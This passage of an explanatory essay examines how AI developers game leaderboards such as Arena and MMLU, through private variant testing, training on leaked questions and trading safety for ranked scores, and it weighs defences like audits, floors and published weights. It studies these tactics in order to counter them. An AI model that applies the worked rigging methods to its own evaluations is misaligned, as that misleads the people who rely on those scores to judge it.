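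Arena has since tightened its rules, though its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), still lets any developer test several variants before release. Arena now marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. If it lists a model before public release and the released version turns out to differ from the one it tested, it removes the model. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, including a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every variant's score. Willison complained that Arena skipped this point in its first response to the study. If a company's top model is the best of 27 attempts, readers could use the other 26 scores to judge how reliably the company builds good models.

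Publishing every score would expose the practice but wouldn't remove the advantage, since people mostly notice a company's highest-ranked model. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a developer openly submitting copies of a model, using Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. Some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models.

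One proposal is for each company to rank its own models in advance. The leaderboard then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models the company ranked above it. Suppose a company submits two identical copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1052 and the second 1069, the second drops to 1052. If the scores are reversed, neither changes. The company's top score is always the first copy's, so the second copy gives the company no extra chance of a lucky high score.

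Under this rule, a company that is unsure which of its models is better may rank them wrongly and pull down a good model's score. It may also misrank them on purpose. For example, if only its weaker model can compete on the open-weight leaderboard, the company may rank that model first so that an unlucky result for the stronger one doesn't lower its score. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest a version that ignores the company's ranking once the votes clearly separate two models.

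### Training on the leaderboard's own questions

Arena sends each visitor's question to two models, and a developer that runs its own model receives every question sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. These questions are useful for training because some are asked again, with 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappearing word for word in January.

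To see how much this could help, the researchers fine-tuned one small model three times, each time with a different share of Arena data in the training mix. They tested the three resulting models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. An AI judge compared each answer with Llama-3.1-8B's answer to the same prompt.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
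|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112%, while the score on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the figure doesn't measure a gain on Arena itself. It is also hard to say how much of the gain is gaming, because a model trained on real requests may have learned to answer them better, which MMLU wouldn't detect. The experiment does show that the benefit was specific to one kind of test, and that companies with more Arena data have an advantage on it.

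### Rewarding some tasks and not others

Economists studied the same problem in schools and factories. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In a case similar to training on the test set, a South Carolina teacher gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve a performance rating.

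In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and an employer who can't see the effort bases pay on imperfect measurements of the results. If the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, a higher reward for one task draws effort away from the others. The reward for an easily measured task should therefore be weaker when the other tasks are hard to measure. Sometimes the employer does best to pay a fixed wage regardless of measured results.

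Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between coding, which a leaderboard measures, and honesty about mistakes, which it doesn't. Let the benefit to users be the square root of the effort on coding plus the square root of the effort on honesty, so each extra unit on the same quality helps less. An even split gives users √50 + √50 = 14.1. A developer who cares only about the leaderboard puts all the effort into coding, and users get √100 = 10. Without a leaderboard, a less motivated developer might put in only 60 units, split evenly, and users would get √30 + √30 = 11.0.

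That comparison depends on what the developer would do without the reward. If it would put in fewer than 50 units of effort, split evenly, users are better off with the leaderboard. Employees on a fixed wage may do balanced work out of habit or pride, but companies competing for customers may not. A leaderboard's publisher also can't replace the reward with a fixed wage, because the reward comes from customers and investors. The publisher can only make the ranking less prominent or leave it out.

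Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs. An AI company can similarly give safety its own team and budget. This protects the team's time, but it protects the model less because both kinds of work still affect the same trained parameters.

### When raising a partial score does harm

Leaving something out of a score can do damage, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when it must. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a goal that covers only some of them. The machine optimizes that goal as far as it can. Resources are limited, so eventually one attribute can rise only if another falls.

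The person is certain to end up worse off if two conditions hold:

1. Changing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility is closed and bounded, whatever that utility is.)
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious harm before it reaches its minimum.

The first condition holds, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each extra unit of an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the extra utility per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute rises. If the first condition fails, harm isn't guaranteed for at least one incomplete goal.

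Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's goal includes only the first two. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement together, the total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls, even though the system keeps doing better on its goal. If none can go below zero, revenue and engagement end up at 7.1 each and the others at 0, for a total of 14.1.

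The partial goal would therefore have been an accurate measure of progress at first, but not later. Early evidence that a leaderboard is improving models doesn't show that it will keep improving them.

The theorem doesn't establish how soon the harm occurs, and leaderboards differ from the theorem's model in ways that may delay or limit it. Developers stop when a further gain costs too much, and customers who notice a neglected quality can complain or leave. The theorem's second condition may also fail. If the score omits answer length, for example, the worst result may be annoying at most, but if it omits safety, the worst result can be bad enough to outweigh any gain in capability.

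### Weights that allow for the developer's response

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the economists' model to benchmark weights. Deriving the best weight for one metric takes four steps. Here w is the value to society of one more unit on the metric, and v is the weight the publisher gives it.

1. The developer puts in effort e, which raises the result by a·e on average and costs c·e²/2. The result also contains noise with variance s.
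2. The developer's payoff is v·a·e − c·e²/2 − r·v²·s/2. The last term is the price of risk, and r measures how much the developer dislikes it.
3. The payoff is highest at e = v·a/c. The result then rises by v·x, where x = a²/c measures how easily effort improves the metric. The effort costs v²·x/2.
4. The publisher chooses v to maximise the total benefit, w·v·x − v²·x/2 − r·v²·s/2. Setting its slope to zero gives w·x − v·x − v·r·s = 0, so

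v = x·w / (x + r·s).

Suppose two metrics are equally valuable to society, with w = 1 for both, and work on one doesn't affect the other. The first is easy to improve and has little noise (x = 4, r·s = 1), so its weight should be 4/5 = 0.8. The second is hard to improve and noisy (x = 1, r·s = 4), so its weight should be 1/5 = 0.2. In this model the weights also set the size of the reward, but a ranking depends only on their ratio, here four to one.

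Easily improved metrics therefore deserve more weight, which seems to contradict the worry that developers will choose whichever metric is easiest to improve. The apparent conflict arises because, in the model, every gain on a metric is a real gain worth w. If developers can raise a result by training on leaked questions, the metric looks easy to improve, but the improvement is worth almost nothing. An evaluator who estimated x from scores and kept w at 1 would give the leaked test a large weight. The model also leaves out qualities that no metric covers, so it can't correct the neglect that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

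The publisher's sum discounts noisy metrics because it includes the risk to developers, who dislike investing in training that may not pay off. With r = 0, the best weight is w, however easy or hard the metric is to improve. Someone who sees no reason to protect AI companies from risk would need another argument for giving noisy tests less weight, such as the less reliable ranking they produce.

Haupt and colleagues then assessed the value, ease of improvement and noise of the questions in OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU. To estimate value, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to automate and how much human involvement to keep. An AI judge matched each question to types of work.

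Few questions concerned the work that people most want AI to help with. In the ranking by the wish for automation, only 6% of the matches fell on activities where workers welcome AI both to do the work and to assist a person. Maths questions did badly. In a sample of 317 questions, each of the 52 maths questions was dominated by at least one general-knowledge question on both measures of workers' wishes.

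The third finding was that fine-tuning on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve results on half of the questions, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) was cheapest for 35% and more pretraining for 14%. The median cost for questions in the pretraining group was 29 times that for questions in the fine-tuning group. Finally, after adjusting for difficulty, results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending to a passage, varied about three times as much between training runs as results on MMLU.

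Haupt and colleagues suggest that equal weights would lead developers to focus on the questions that fine-tuning improves easily and neglect the others. By their own formula, this isn't clearly a mistake, because when qualities are equally valuable, it makes sense to improve the easiest ones first.

The finding about maths is weaker than it sounds. The judge matched maths questions to activities such as processing information, where workers were less keen on AI, but a maths test may still predict how well a model does work that people want help with. The researchers also say that the survey covers only workers and leaves out consumers, students and safety. They measured cost on models with 4 billion parameters and noise on models with 410 million, far smaller than leading models. They don't calculate final weights, so the audit can be used to flag doubtful questions but not yet to produce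 a ranking.

### How many tests a cheat needs

The formula for combining results affects how much cheating it takes to win. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues took each model on a leaderboard in turn and calculated the smallest number of tests its developer would have to train on to put it first. They assumed that training on a test raises the model's result there to 100% and changes nothing else. These are the medians across models:

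| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

An arithmetic mean is easy to rig because one huge gain counts as much as many small ones. Suppose a model averages 60% across MMLU's 57 subjects and the leader averages 75%. The model is 57 × 15 = 855 points behind in total. If it scores 40% on its 15 weakest subjects, training on those until it scores 100% adds 15 × 60 = 900 points, which is enough to overtake the leader.

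Under mean win rate, a perfect score counts no more than narrowly beating every rival. Suppose the same model beats half of its 21 rivals on each subject and the leader beats 95%. The gap is 0.45 per subject, or 25.65 across all 57 subjects. Training on one subject adds 0.5 to the model's total and lowers the leader's by about 0.05, so the model would have to train on 47 subjects to catch up.

These medians describe typical models, but the developers most likely to cheat already have models near the top. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could reach first place under the arithmetic mean by training on five subjects or fewer. Under mean win rate only one could (5%), and it must be the existing leader, which needs no training. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share is 0.98% under the arithmetic mean and 0.49% under mean win rate. Pairwise majority has the lowest share, 0.33%, so mean win rate isn't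 always the hardest rule to rig for a developer with a strong model.

Finding the smallest set of tests is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This does little to prevent gaming, because the researchers found the exact smallest set for both leaderboards with standard software.

Their calculation also uses a fixed list of models. In the earlier example, adding two more models like D moved B ahead of C under mean win rate. Submitting two bad models takes much less work than training on 44 subjects and is harder to call cheating. HELM's organisers used average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025 partly because mean win rate depends on which models are listed. A publisher could keep mean win rate and prevent this by counting wins only against a fixed reference list, but would have to replace the list once most new models beat every model on it.

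### Defences and their costs

Private tests are the most direct way to prevent developers from training on test material. They are expensive because someone has to keep writing new questions, and outsiders can't check those questions for errors or bias. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes any evaluator that hides part of its process as private, which includes Arena as well as companies that write their own hidden tests. The questions stop being secret when the evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's servers. Evaluators can ask the developer to promise not to keep the questions, or they can test only models they can download, but testing only downloadable models excludes many of the best ones.

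Changing an index's components makes it less worthwhile for developers to specialise in one test. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support this in theory. In their recommendation example, an extra unit of any attribute is equally valuable but uses up more resources the higher that attribute already is. The goal should therefore cover whichever attributes are lowest, which are revenue and engagement at first, then diversity and well-being if those fall below 5. They prove that such updates keep improving the overall outcome if the machine wastes no resources and changes the attributes slowly compared with how often the goal is updated. An index revised once a year may not meet the last condition if developers release models every few weeks.

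Every change also breaks the comparison with older scores. In October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began using an AI judge to score agents' failed commands, because its old rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. The new metric is probably better, but an agent's score can change even if the agent hasn't. New questions also have to differ in kind from the old ones, since a developer who has trained on last year's questions will do well on new ones in the same style.

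A floor stops developers from giving up a measured quality entirely, but gives them no reason to exceed it. Suppose a ranking excludes models that score below 60% on safety and orders the rest by success alone. C has 90% on safety, so its developer can give up 30 points and still qualify. If each point of safety given up adds one point of success, C can go from 40% success to 70% and overtake B, which has 62%. Keeping safety in the weighted sum as well as setting a floor reduces the incentive to make this trade. Neither the floor nor the weighted sum protects a quality that nobody measures.

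In a random audit, the evaluator picks a few models after release and tests the public versions on fresh tasks. This can catch leaked questions and released models that differ from the tested ones. Audits are cheaper than new tests for every model, but they deter cheating only if the penalty is large. If there is a 10% chance of an audit that always detects cheating and cancels the gain, developers still benefit on average from cheating unless the penalty is at least nine times the gain. Removal from a leaderboard and the resulting embarrassment may not be a large enough penalty.

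Honest developers will sometimes fail audits, too. A model that truly solves 80% of tasks will score 72% or less on 100 fresh tasks about 3% of the time. A second audit before any penalty would prevent most of these mistakes, but it would require more fresh tasks.

Hiding the weights won't stop developers from aiming at the exact exchange rates between metrics if the publisher releases the total scores and the result on each metric. Developers can easily work out the weights from these. With three metrics and weights that add up to 1, two models are enough. If model A has values of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.50 and a total of 0.620, and model B has values of 0.62, 0.62 and 0.75 and a total of 0.646, the weights must be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It is usually better to publish the weights and hide the test questions, because keeping the weights secret would mean hiding the results that buyers need most, and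 nobody could check whether the weights favoured a particular company.

The publisher could instead announce a range of weights and draw from it at random after submissions close. Developers would have a reason to do well across the whole range, and readers would still learn the weights. But chance would decide close contests. For example, if the cost weight were fixed at 0.2 and the success weight drawn uniformly between 0.3 and 0.5, C would have a 7 in 8 chance of coming first and A a 1 in 8 chance.
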